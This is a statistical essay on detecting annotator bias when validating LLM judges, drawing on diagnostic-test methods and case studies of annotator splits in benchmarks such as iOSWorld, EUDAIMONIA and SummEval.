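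### When the items differ instead of the annotators

Even if A and B both label every item correctly, a judge's accuracy shifts with the share of items that truly pass. Suppose 80% of A's items truly pass but only 20% of B's do. The lenient judge from the last example scores 0.89 on A's items and 0.71 on B's, while the strict judge scores 0.71 and 0.89. It looks as if A is lenient and B is strict, although neither has made a mistake. If all the judges on the panel were lenient, their accuracy would drop by similar amounts on B's items, and B would look biased.

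The effect can be large with a real judge. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had language models check one another's answers to MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with images and an answer key. GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of the correct answers and 40.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, its accuracy would be 79% on a subset where 80% of the answers were correct and 65% on one where 20% were.

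Balanced accuracy removes this confound if the annotators are perfect. The lenient and strict judges would each score 0.80 on any mix of items. A difference in balanced accuracy between subsets is therefore more informative than a difference in accuracy, because it means that at least one annotator makes errors or that the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the subsets.

It doesn't show which annotator is worse, because the item mix matters again once annotators make errors. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the formula for a medical test that researchers compare with an imperfect reference test. In the notation used here, it is

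apparent sensitivity = *s*ⱼ − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*ₐ)*d*ⱼ / (share of items the annotator passes).

Suppose A and B are equally lenient, with the sensitivity of 1.0 and specificity of 0.6 used above, and a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. The judge's apparent sensitivity is 0.83 on A's items, 80% of which truly pass, and 0.41 on B's, 20% of which do. Its apparent specificity is 0.90 on both sets, so its balanced accuracy falls from 0.86 on A's to 0.65 on B's. The drop occurs because bad answers make up four times as large a share of B's set, which gives B more of them to pass by mistake even though B is no more lenient than A.

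Items also differ in difficulty, which can change the judge's sensitivity and specificity themselves. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, stress that a diagnostic test's accuracy is specific to the population tested. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) states the corresponding assumption for automated judges. A judge satisfies "strong constancy" if its error rates are the same for every AI system it evaluates, and "moderate constancy" if they are the same for every system except itself. If A labelled one system's answers and B labelled another's, a gap between their subsets may arise because the judge is more accurate on one system than on the other.

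Assigning items to annotators at random ensures that the two subsets differ in mix and difficulty only by chance. A gap in the judge's accuracy too large for chance then proves that A and B label differently, provided that the judge ran in the same way on both subsets. The gap doesn't prove which annotator follows the rules.

### Biases that the comparison misses or reverses

The agreement formula describes each annotator only by sensitivity and specificity. Two annotators with the same rates therefore produce the same column of scores, however poor those rates are, so the comparison misses a bias that all annotators share.

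Opposite biases can also produce the same judge accuracy. When half the items truly pass, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 scores 0.68 against both the lenient annotator and the strict one. If those two annotators labelled the same items, they would disagree on 40% of them, yet they would look interchangeable from this judge's scores.

When the judge shares an error with one annotator, comparing its scores can make the wrong annotator look biased. Suppose half of all answers are good, a fifth of the good ones are very short, and the grading rules don't mention length. Annotator A follows the rules, while annotator B and the judge both fail every very short answer. None of them makes any other mistake. The judge's true accuracy is 0.90, which is also its score against A, but it scores 1.00 against B. A researcher who took the lower score as a sign of bias would investigate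 A, even though only A followed the rules. Adding more judges wouldn't help if they also failed very short answers.

If B and the judge had made the same number of errors independently, the judge would have scored 0.84 against B. In general, shared errors add

2 × [*p* × *k*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *k*₀]

to the agreement, where *k*₁ is the covariance between the two raters' verdicts on truly passing items and *k*₀ the covariance on truly failing ones. Both are zero under conditional independence. Subtil and colleagues show that independent errors in a reference can't raise the apparent sensitivity or specificity of a useful test, but that shared errors can raise them above their true values. Sharing errors doesn't require any common prejudice. Two medical tests that both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones will often miss the same patients. A judge and an annotator who both overlook subtle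 mistakes in an answer will agree too often for the same reason.

For example, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19 missed 15.4% of the people a laboratory PCR test had found to be infected. But PCR tests also miss infections, often because the swab picked up no virus. A rapid test on a swab from the same place will then probably miss them too. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calculates that if PCR missed 10% of infections and never gave a false positive, the rapid test actually missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections.

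### Correcting a judge's accuracy for known human error

If a researcher knows how often an annotator errs, the agreement formula can be solved for the judge's true accuracy. When both raters are equally accurate on passing and failing items,

*q*ⱼ = 1/2 + (agreement − 1/2) / (2*q*ₐ − 1).

A judge that scores 0.65 against a 75% accurate annotator is therefore 80% accurate.

Choi and colleagues give a version for annotators whose sensitivity and specificity differ. Let *r* be the share of items that the annotator passes, *x* the share that both raters pass, and *y* the share that the judge passes and the annotator fails. With *d*ₐ = *s*ₐ + *c*ₐ − 1, their equations lead to

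*p* = (*r* + *c*ₐ − 1) / *d*ₐ,

*s*ⱼ = [*c*ₐ*x* − (1 − *c*ₐ)*y*] / (*p* × *d*ₐ),

1 − *c*ⱼ = [*s*ₐ*y* − (1 − *s*ₐ)*x*] / ((1 − *p*) × *d*ₐ).

For the strict judge and the lenient annotator, *r* is 0.70, *x* is 0.335 and *y* is 0.015. The equations give *p* = 0.5, a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.95, so the judge's accuracy is 0.80 rather than the 0.62 in the table.

The correction depends heavily on the rates used in it. If the researcher believed the annotator's specificity was 0.7 when it was really 0.6, the corrected accuracy would be 0.74. Dividing by *d*ₐ also magnifies chance variation, which becomes a serious problem when the annotator is little better than guessing. The correction also assumes conditional independence, so it fails in the example of the short answers.

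The annotator's error rates usually come from a smaller set of items that experts have adjudicated carefully. Walter and Irwig warn against treating one observer, such as a senior clinician, as infallible, because this biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. A researcher who has a trustworthy adjudicated set can measure B's bias on it directly, so the correction is useful for grading the judges but isn't needed to find the biased annotator. Choi and colleagues note that one fallible human label per item generally doesn't determine accuracy without outside information or repeated labels.

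### Whether the data can determine every error rate

Medical researchers often have two imperfect tests and no way to establish who is really ill. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that researchers can still estimate both tests' error rates by giving both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of disease.

The method works because there are as many data points as unknowns. In each population, a person can test positive on both tests, on the first only, on the second only, or on neither. Once the total is fixed, three of the four counts are free to vary, so two populations give six data points. There are also six unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each test, and the share of people with the disease in each population. Each count supplies an equation. In population *i*, for instance, the share of people who test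 positive on both tests is

*p*ᵢ*s*₁*s*₂ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂).

The calculation assumes that the tests' errors are conditionally independent and that each test has the same error rates in both populations. The disease must also be more common in one population than in the other. If it is equally common in both, the second population repeats the equations of the first. According to Lewis and Torgerson, the method can perform very poorly even when the disease's prevalence in the two populations is similar but not equal.

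*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) applies the method to machine-learning classifiers and gives explicit formulas for the solution. The formulas contain a square root that can be positive or negative, so there are two solutions, one of which is the other with "truly positive" and "truly negative" swapped. The researcher keeps the plausible one, in which the raters do better than chance. Sometimes the number under the root is negative and there is no solution.

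A judge and two annotators on divided items look like a case for this method. There are two sets of items and two labels for each item. But A labelled one set and B the other, so the human rater changes between sets. The unknowns are two rates for the judge, two for A, two for B and the share of truly passing items in each set. That makes eight unknowns for six data points, and quite different explanations can fit the data exactly:

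| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge (sensitivity, specificity) | 0.94, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.94 |
| Annotator A (sensitivity, specificity) | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.83, 1.00 |
| Annotator B (sensitivity, specificity) | 1.00, 0.83 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Share of A's items that truly pass | 50% | 60% |
| Share of B's items that truly pass | 40% | 50% |

A may make only random errors while B is lenient, or A may be strict while B makes only random errors. Both explanations predict the same counts, so labelling more items in the same way wouldn't show which is correct. In every 1,000 of A's items, A and the judge both pass 430 and both fail 390, the judge alone passes 110, and A alone passes 70. In every 1,000 of B's items, B and the judge both pass 390 and both fail 430, the judge alone passes 70, and B alone passes 110.

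Even with random assignment, there are seven unknowns and only five data points. Both sets then have the same share of truly passing items, which removes one unknown. But the judge also passes the same share of both sets, so its pass rate on the second set no longer counts as a separate data point.

With a second judge, each item has three labels, which can form eight patterns, so each set gives seven free counts and the two sets give fourteen. The unknowns rise only to ten, because the new judge adds a sensitivity and a specificity. Even one set is enough, since by Lewis and Torgerson's count, three tests in one population have seven unknowns and seven data points. The researcher can therefore estimate the judges' error rates separately for A's items and B's, and compare the estimates to see whether the rates differ. Two annotators and one judge labeling the same items also provide the three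 labels needed.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the equations that make three raters sufficient. If errors are conditionally independent, the covariance between two raters' verdicts is *p*(1 − *p*) times the product of their Youden's indices. Three raters give three such covariances, and combining them isolates each rater:

(cov₁₂ × cov₁₃) / cov₂₃ = *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*₁².

The third central moment measures how the three verdicts vary together. It equals *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) × *d*₁*d*₂*d*₃, and with the covariances it determines *p*. Each rater's Youden's index (*d*) and pass rate then give that rater's sensitivity and specificity. Two raters have only one covariance, which isn't enough to determine each rater's Youden's index.

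All of this depends on conditional independence. Lewis and Torgerson describe how to add terms for related errors, each of which uses up one data point. With two judges, allowing their errors to be related on passing items and on failing items adds two unknowns, making twelve for fourteen data points. These twelve still can't be determined, because having at least as many data points as unknowns is necessary but not sufficient. Two judges whose errors are related in an unknown way amount to one judge with four possible verdicts (pass–pass, pass–fail, fail–pass and fail–fail), so the ambiguity of a single judge returns.

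Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, advises choosing classifiers that work on different principles, such as a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier rather than two decision trees, so that they don't err for the same reasons. This advice is hard to follow with language models. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, list several reasons to expect related errors, including shared training text, shared benchmarks and models trained on other models' output. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* reports such dependence between real judges. A good statistical fit doesn't rule out dependence. Subtil and colleagues cite Albert and Dodd's demonstration that statistical models with different assumptions about dependence can fit the same data equally well and still give different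 accuracies. The same problem affects models that estimate annotators' strictness from labels alone.

### What remains without conditional independence

Without an assumption about how the judges' errors are related, their verdicts don't even show how many items truly pass. Chen and colleagues prove this by supposing that the verdicts follow exactly the same pattern on truly passing items as on truly failing ones. The observed verdicts would then be consistent with any share of passing items from 0% to 100%. Adding judges or prompts doesn't help. Assuming that truly passing items receive at least as many passes as truly failing ones doesn't help either, because the two could still receive equal numbers.

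Outside information can narrow the range. Suppose earlier tests show that a judge's sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity at least *b*. If the judge passes a share *w* of the items, then, as Chen and colleagues show,

(*w* + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ *p* ≤ *w* / *a*.

Economists call such a result partial identification: the data and assumptions confine a quantity to a range without fixing its value.

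These limits can sometimes prove that an annotator is strict. In the invented example from the start, Judge 3 had a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and passed 50% of B's answers, so the true share of good answers must lie between 44% and 56%. B passed only 40%. For every 1,000 answers, B must therefore have wrongly failed at least 44 more than were wrongly passed. The true figure was 100, well above this minimum. The minimum holds even if the judge's errors are not independent of B's, but only if the judge is at least 90% accurate on both the good and the bad answers in B's own set, which a test on other items can't guarantee.

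Obradović works out the limits for the opposite case, in which the reference's error rates are known and the test's are not. In one example, the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and the test agrees with it on 90% of cases, evenly split between positive and negative results. Correcting for the reference's errors on the assumption that the two err independently would put the test's sensitivity and specificity at 1.0. Without that assumption, both could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.0. The range narrows to between 0.8 and 0.9 if the test has a "tendency to wrongly agree", which means that when the reference makes an error, the test is more likely than not to make the same one.

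By the same reasoning, a modest gap proves little. Suppose annotators A and B are both 90% accurate, and a judge agrees with A on 90% of items and with B on 84%. The judge's true accuracy is between 80% and 100% on A's items and between 74% and 94% on B's, so it could easily be 85% on both. With no difference in accuracy between the subsets, the whole six-point gap would arise because the judge's errors coincide with A's more often than with B's.

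A researcher can set a limit on how strongly judges' errors are related, which assumes less than full independence but more than nothing. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* tries this in a simulation with three judges, where the true rate was 0.525. Assuming independence gave an estimate of 0.502, while allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range from 0.413 to 0.597. The limit has to come from human calibration, separate experiments or a range fixed in advance, not from the same three judges' verdicts. As the simulated dependence grew, the average error of the estimate without human labels rose from 0.0085 to 0.0343. With human labels for a random 10% of the items, the average error stayed below 0.01.

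## Evidence from benchmarks whose items were divided among annotators

When each annotator labels different items, a judge may have lower accuracy on one annotator's items because of that person's labels or because of the items themselves. Geva and colleagues faced the same problem in 2019, when they split three datasets by the person who wrote each example.

### An early study of people who wrote examples

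The three datasets test language understanding. For MNLI, crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA, they wrote multiple-choice questions about science facts, including the wrong answers. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions that connect two everyday concepts. The study therefore concerns habits of writing as well as labels. When annotators only assign labels, they produce no text for a model to exploit, but the study's method is still close to the check described here because it compares a model's accuracy across annotators.

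Geva and colleagues first trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, with and without a code identifying the writer of each example. They then trained it on examples from some writers and tested it on examples from the others. To measure how much worse it did with unfamiliar writers, they compared the result with that from a random split of the same size.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without writer's code | Accuracy with it | Change on five groups of unseen writers |
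|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

Giving the model the writer's identity raised accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The last column covers groups of five people who each wrote few examples, so some test sets had only about 50. Even so, OpenBookQA shows a large drop for every group.

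The results for the most productive writers were less consistent. When the researchers held out one prolific OpenBookQA writer at a time, the change in accuracy ranged from −13.5 to +8.2 points. A model can do better on an unfamiliar writer whose questions are easy, so these changes reflect both the writers' habits and the difficulty of their questions.

Geva and colleagues tested whether a model did badly on a writer's questions because they were hard or because it hadn't seen the writer's habits. They moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the writer's examples into the training set and removed as many others to keep its size constant. They reasoned that a few examples would help little if the questions were hard, but a lot if the model had only lacked exposure to the writer's habits. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for the top five writers of both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It barely moved for MNLI,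 which suggests that MNLI's writers differed mostly in the difficulty of their questions. However, a writer's questions may also share a topic, and a few examples could teach the model the topic.

*Cascading Biases*, a 2022 follow-up, studies annotators' use of shortcuts. It compares models trained on examples from the third of annotators who relied most on a given shortcut with models trained on equally many examples from randomly chosen annotators. For almost every shortcut, the models trained on the shortcut-reliant annotators did worse on the remaining examples.

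Geva and colleagues recommended that different annotators produce the training and test sets. Practice is still mixed. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) includes a split of this kind, but in the shared task described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), every annotator in the test sets had also appeared in training or development. Whether the test annotators are new also matters when models predict individual people's labels. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) tested such models on eight datasets. When the test set contained only new annotators, a BERT model that saw just the text beat every version with added annotator information on six of the eight.

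A judge trained on human labels can make the check misleading. If its training data included A's labels but not B's, its verdicts may match A's labels more often than B's for that reason alone.

### Four annotators in *iOSWorld*

*iOSWorld* includes a table of results for each annotator, and each annotator labelled different items. Its agents carry out tasks on a simulated iPhone whose 26 apps hold the messages, payments and travel plans of one fictional person. The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, sees the screenshots and the agent's actions and final answer. To validate the judge, four annotators divided up 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. They marked each run as a success or a failure and graded it on criteria such as whether the agent opened the right app or sent the message.

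| Annotator | Runs | Judge's accuracy | Disagreements | Kappa on whole runs | Criteria | Kappa on criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 0.83 | 8 | 0.64 | 397 | 0.72 |
| B | 28 | 0.93 | 2 | 0.84 | 248 | 0.67 |
| C | 27 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.92 | 232 | 0.67 |
| D | 26 | 0.88 | 3 | 0.77 | 217 | 0.69 |

The numbers of disagreements can be calculated from the accuracies. A had 8 of the 14 disagreements but also labelled the most runs. If the disagreements had been proportional to workload, A would have had 5.1, B 3.1, C 3.0 and D 2.8. A chi-square test comparing the actual counts with these gives a statistic of 3.66 on 3 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.30, though the test is rough with counts this small. Fisher's exact test on the widest gap, between A and C, gives a p-value of 0.14, without correcting for having picked the widest of six gaps.

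The 95% intervals for the judge's true accuracy are also wide, from 0.70 to 0.91 against A and from 0.82 to 0.99 against C, and they overlap.

None of this shows that the annotators are consistent. The judge's accuracy was 93% against B, C and D together, about 10 points higher than against A, with an approximate interval of −3 to 22 points for the gap. By the sample-size reasoning given earlier, comparing 47 runs with 81 would reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points or more. If A had wrongly failed one in five of the successful runs, which were about 40% of the total, about 8% of A's labels would change and the judge's accuracy against A would fall by at most 8 points. That is too small to detect reliably, so an annotator could be quite strict without it being visible in the table.

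The *iOSWorld* team did look for strictness and saw no clear sign of it in any annotator. Their evidence is that the annotators passed between 36% and 50% of their runs and the judge passed between 36% and 46% of the same runs. These ranges can be taken further, because only two sets of counts fit all the published accuracies, kappas, pass rates and error totals:

| Annotator | Passed by annotator | Passed by judge | Passed by annotator alone | Passed by judge alone |
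|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 (or 19) | 18 (or 17) | 4 (or 5) | 4 (or 3) |
| B | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 11 (or 10) | 10 (or 11) | 1 (or 0) | 0 (or 1) |
| D | 13 | 12 | 2 | 1 |

A's disagreements with the judge split about evenly between runs that only A passed and runs that only the judge passed. If A were strict, many more would be runs that only the judge passed. For each of the four annotators, the judge's pass rate is also within about 4 points of the annotator's. These results support the team's reading, at least for strictness relative to the judge, but only weakly. If A and the judge disagreed on many more runs, the share of those runs that only the judge passed could plausibly be anything from 16% to 84%.

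(Elsewhere, *iOSWorld* gives the human pass rate on these 128 runs as 35.2%. That must be a slip, since every annotator passed a larger share than that. The error counts imply 52 passes, or 40.6%.)

### Why A agrees least on whole runs and most on criteria

Annotator A has the lowest kappa on whole runs and the highest on criteria. *iOSWorld* suggests that the whole-run disagreements come from borderline cases in which the agent met most but not all of the criteria, rather than from A reading the criteria differently.

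The explanation is plausible because agreeing on more criteria doesn't guarantee agreeing on the overall verdict. Suppose a run has eight criteria. If the annotator thinks the agent met all eight and the judge thinks it met seven, they agree on seven criteria but reach opposite overall verdicts. In another run with eight criteria, both think the agent missed the same three, and they disagree about two of the other five. They agree on only six criteria, but both fail the run.

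The totals are consistent with this explanation. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 148 of the 1,094 criteria (13.5%). With about 8.5 criteria per run, they would have agreed on every criterion in only about 29% of runs if the disagreements had fallen at random, yet they gave the same overall verdict on 89%. Most disagreements about a criterion evidently didn't change the overall verdict, because they fell on runs with another failure that both had noticed. An annotator who happened to receive many near-successes would have a lower kappa on whole runs, however carefully they worked.

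A's first place could easily be due to chance. The criterion-level kappas differ by only 0.05, and each would have a standard error of about 0.04 or 0.05 even if all the criteria were independent, which criteria from the same run are not.

The 397 criteria are still useful evidence about A. An annotator who worked carelessly or misread many of the criteria should have a low kappa on them, and A doesn't. A may still have turned criteria into an overall verdict differently from the other annotators, for instance by forgiving a small omission. GPT-5.4 Mini was told to pass a run only if the agent fully achieved the goal, and the share of runs it passed was within about 2 points of the share on which it found every criterion met. Making the same comparison for each annotator would not require a judge. If A often passed runs with an unmet criterion and the others never did, A would be applying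 a different rule.

### Different runs, agents and judges

*iOSWorld* reports that each annotator reviewed a subset of the runs, but not how the subsets were chosen. The kind of task affects how the judge errs. On 26 single-app tasks, its only errors were passing three runs that the annotators had failed. On 58 multi-app tasks, its only errors were failing five runs that the annotators had passed. A split this clean would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. An annotator with mostly single-app tasks would therefore look strict next to this judge, and one with mostly multi-app tasks would look lenient.

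The overall accuracies vary less, at 88% for single-app tasks, 91% for multi-app tasks and 86% for tasks that depend on the user's personal history. A's 83% and C's 96% lie outside that range, so the mix of these categories can't explain the gap between them. Other differences between the runs might explain it. The judge matched the annotators on every criterion about tapping or selecting something, but disagreed with them on about 15% of criteria about what the agent had reported.

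The team later collected labels for 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 32 by GPT-5.4 Mini. Agreement was 75% and 81% respectively, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the new labels came from single annotators, who had not gone through the calibration used for the original set. The lower agreement could therefore be due to the change of agent, the change in labelling, or the small number of runs.

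More judges would help to tell these explanations apart, and the team had six score the same 128 runs. Their kappas with the annotators ranged from 0.51 for GPT-5.4 to 0.79 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 was by far the strictest, failing 27 runs that the annotators had passed and passing only one that they had failed. As shown earlier, a panel of judges that differ in strictness can reveal the direction of an annotator's errors.

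*iOSWorld* doesn't break the six-judge comparison down by annotator. This breakdown would require no new labels, only a record of who annotated each run, and would show whether all six judges were less accurate on A's runs or only GPT-5.4 Mini was. Six judges would not provide six times as much evidence as one, because they often agree with one another. Excluding GPT-5.4, agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.74 to 0.90.

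### Pairs of annotators in *EUDAIMONIA*

*EUDAIMONIA* split 90 model responses into three groups of 30 and assigned two of its six annotators to each group, so each annotator shared its responses with only one other. The annotators decided whether a response broke a given rule, such as the rule against flattering the user. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 90 responses.

| Group | Judge's agreement with each annotator (kappa) | Agreement between the annotators (kappa) | Items they labelled differently | Judge's side on those items |
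|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 90.0% (0.77), A2 76.7% (0.43) | 86.7% (0.70) | 4 | A1 on 4, A2 on 0 |
| 2 | A3 93.3% (0.86), A4 90.0% (0.80) | 96.7% (0.93) | 1 | A3 on 1, A4 on 0 |
| 3 | A5 86.7% (0.71), A6 83.3% (0.63) | 83.3% (0.63) | 5 | A5 on 3, A6 on 2 |

The last column can be calculated from the others. In the first group, the judge matched A1 on 27 items and A2 on 23. Only items on which the two annotators differ can produce this gap of four, and there were four such items, so the judge must have agreed with A1 on all of them.

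A2 has the lowest agreement in the table, 17 points below A3, the highest. But A2 and A3 labelled different responses. The judge's average agreement with the two annotators was 83% in the first group and 92% in the second. The annotators also agreed with each other more often in the second group, 97% of the time against 87%. Those 30 responses may have been easier, or A3 and A4 may think alike. About half of the 17-point gap is a difference between the groups, and no analysis of these labels can attribute that half to A2.

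The comparison between A1 and A2 has fewer confounders because they labelled the same 30 responses, and the judge's single verdict on each response was compared with both labels. Neither the mix of rules nor the difficulty of the responses can therefore explain why the judge agreed with A1 more often. The remaining explanations are how A1 and A2 labelled the responses, a mistake that the judge shares with A1, and chance.

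Chance could plausibly explain why the judge sided with the same person on all four items where the two disagreed. If the judge were equally likely to side with either person, the probability of this would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. Treating the two sets of labels as separate samples would give a p-value of 0.30, so pairing them helps, but with four disagreements no outcome could have been significant at the 5% level. Even five out of five would give 0.0625.

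A2's labels also show no strong lean. The three kappas for the first group are possible only if three of A2's four disagreements with A1 went one way and the fourth went the other. The figures don't show whether the three were extra violations or missed ones, but four disagreements are too few to suggest that A2 was generally strict or lenient.

Two more judges scored the same 90 responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 agreed 81.1% of the time. As with *iOSWorld*, the published figures combine the annotators, so they don't show whether these two judges also agreed with A1 on those four items.

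*EUDAIMONIA* also reports a second study, in which six annotators, again in pairs, labelled 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine rules. The judge matched the annotators 97.5% of the time on whether a model had invented personal experiences, but only 70% of the time on flattery and on undue deference, though the paired annotators agreed with each other on flattery 90% of the time. The 27.5-point range across rules is wider than any gap between annotators in the first study. The judge's accuracy could therefore differ widely between two equally good annotators if one received mostly flattery items and the other mostly items about invented experiences.

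### How far item difficulty moves a judge

In a larger dataset, we can see the effect of difficulty with the annotators held roughly constant. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes UPHELD, a collection of dialogues by professional script writers. Language models wrote alternative versions of the next line at each point in a dialogue. Five annotators then rated whether each version matched the original in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable thing to say.

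Subasic and colleagues grouped the items by how many of the five annotators chose the most common rating, then measured how often a judge that answered yes or no matched that rating. The judge matched it 75.5% of the time when only two annotators agreed, 80% when three or four agreed, and 93% when all five agreed, a difference of 17.5 points between the lowest and highest agreement. The pattern was similar when the judge was asked to explain its answers, with rates of 72%, 78% and 92%.

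Items with low agreement are harder to judge, but they also have less reliable labels. When only two people in five chose a rating, that rating may be wrong, and the judge may lose points for not matching it. One sign of this is that even ROUGE-L, a formula that measures overlapping sequences of words, tracked people's content ratings better when they agreed. Its correlation with the ratings rose from 0.56 on the least agreed items to 0.68 on the most agreed. The subtlety of a reply doesn't affect how ROUGE-L measures overlap, so at least some of the improvement probably comes from more reliable labels or from more obvious differences between the two lines.

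The relative size of the two parts hardly matters for a per-annotator table, because both are properties of the items. An annotator who receives contested items will look worse on both.

The UPHELD figures also suggest how uneven the items must be to produce a given gap. Suppose half of one annotator's items are unanimous and only a quarter of another's are, and three or four people in five would agree on all the rest. The judge's expected accuracy is 86.5% on the first set and about 83% on the second, a gap of about 3 points from an imbalance that could easily arise by accident. A gap of 13 points, like the one between A and C in *iOSWorld*, would take an imbalance as extreme as unanimous agreement on all of C's runs and agreement by only three or four people in five on all of A's. UPHELD's dialogues are not phone tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that uneven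 difficulty explains small gaps much better than large ones.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) takes a related approach, comparing judges with people separately on high-, partial- and low-consensus items. It scores the judge against the pooled human label, and a held-out person against the median of the remaining people. If both do badly on the low-consensus items, the judge's low score is weak evidence of a problem specific to the judge. This approach needs several labels per item, so it can't be used when each item went to only one annotator.

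### Assigning items at random

The simplest remedy is to assign items randomly, by shuffling them before dividing them among annotators. Without shuffling, annotators often take consecutive blocks of a file, so if the file is sorted by topic or agent, each annotator gets different kinds of items. Shuffling still leaves some chance differences, but an ordinary significance test already accounts for them.

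The remaining imbalance is usually modest. If a quarter of all items are unanimous, as in UPHELD, and two annotators each receive 30 random items, their shares of unanimous items will typically differ by about 11 percentage points. The judge is roughly 13 to 15 points more accurate on unanimous items than on the rest, so this difference changes its accuracy by less than 2 points.

Stratification balances the annotators' shares on any feature known in advance. The researcher groups the items by that feature and divides each group evenly among the annotators. In *iOSWorld*, each of the four annotators would have received 32 runs: six or seven single-app tasks, fourteen or fifteen multi-app tasks and eleven that depend on personal history. Difficulty is harder to stratify by, because nobody knows it before the labelling. One substitute is to run the judges first and group the items by how far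 the judges agree with one another. This uses no human labels, so it can't favour an annotator, but it will misplace items on which all the judges make the same mistake.

Neither remedy makes up for too few items. With 32 runs per annotator, a comparison of one *iOSWorld* annotator with the other three would still reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more.

If the labelling is already finished, the researcher can stratify the analysis. In the permutation test described earlier, this means shuffling the annotators' names only among items of the same kind, such as single-app tasks.

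*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) uses the strictest version of this, shuffling names only among people who labelled the same item. It tests whether each annotator has a stable style in the explanations they wrote for their labels. In *VariErr NLI*, 15 of the 20 features of the explanations differed between annotators by more than the shuffled data would predict. Since every shuffle keeps the items fixed, these differences can't come from which items each person received. The test can't be used on fully divided data, because each item has only one name to shuffle.

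A project can get some of this benefit without having everyone label every item. *Essential-Web v1.0* split six people into two groups of three, and everyone in a group labelled the same 575 documents. With that many labels per person, a comparison of two people in the same group could reliably detect a gap of 5 or 6 points in a judge's accuracy, and pairing their labels by document would make smaller gaps detectable. But the two groups had no documents in common.

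Rotating the pairs would fix this without any extra labelling. Six annotators can form 15 different pairs. If each pair in *EUDAIMONIA* had labelled six of the 90 responses, every annotator would still have labelled 30 and every response would still have had two labels. But A2 would have shared six responses with each of the other five annotators instead of 30 with A1 alone. A judge that kept matching the other annotator's label over A2's would then have agreed with five different people.

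## Evidence from different annotators labelling the same items

When two annotators label the same items, a gap in the judge's accuracy between them can't be due to one having easier items or a larger share of failing ones. But their working conditions may still differ. One group may have had clearer instructions, a chance to correct its labels or stricter recruitment, and any of these could change the labels without anyone being biased. Such differences are one possible reason why the two main comparisons of annotator pools had opposite results.

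### How SummEval's two panels worked

In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles, and two panels each scored all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The criteria were coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (whether individual sentences are well formed) and relevance (whether the summary keeps the important content and little else).

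Both panels received the same instructions, but the researchers recruited them differently. Five crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk scored each summary. They needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate, and they earned about $12 an hour. The three experts had all written about automatic summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis.

The experts also had a second round, in which they revisited scores that differed by more than two points from a colleague's and could see one another's scores. Krippendorff's alpha among the experts rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers had one round and reached an alpha of 0.49, slightly above the experts' first-round figure.

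Fabbri and colleagues averaged the experts' and crowdworkers' scores separately and found almost no correlation between the two sets of averages. For one summary, which contained the phrase "camera camera camera", the experts gave 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowdworkers gave 2.8 and 3.2.

### Judges that agreed with the experts

Narayanan scored the summaries with six judges from one family, Qwen2.5, which range from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Because the scores run from 1 to 5, the measure is the correlation between the judge's scores and a panel's average, not accuracy. The results for the largest judge are:

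| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge's correlation with the experts is higher by 0.41 to 0.58, and all four 95% intervals for the difference are well above zero.

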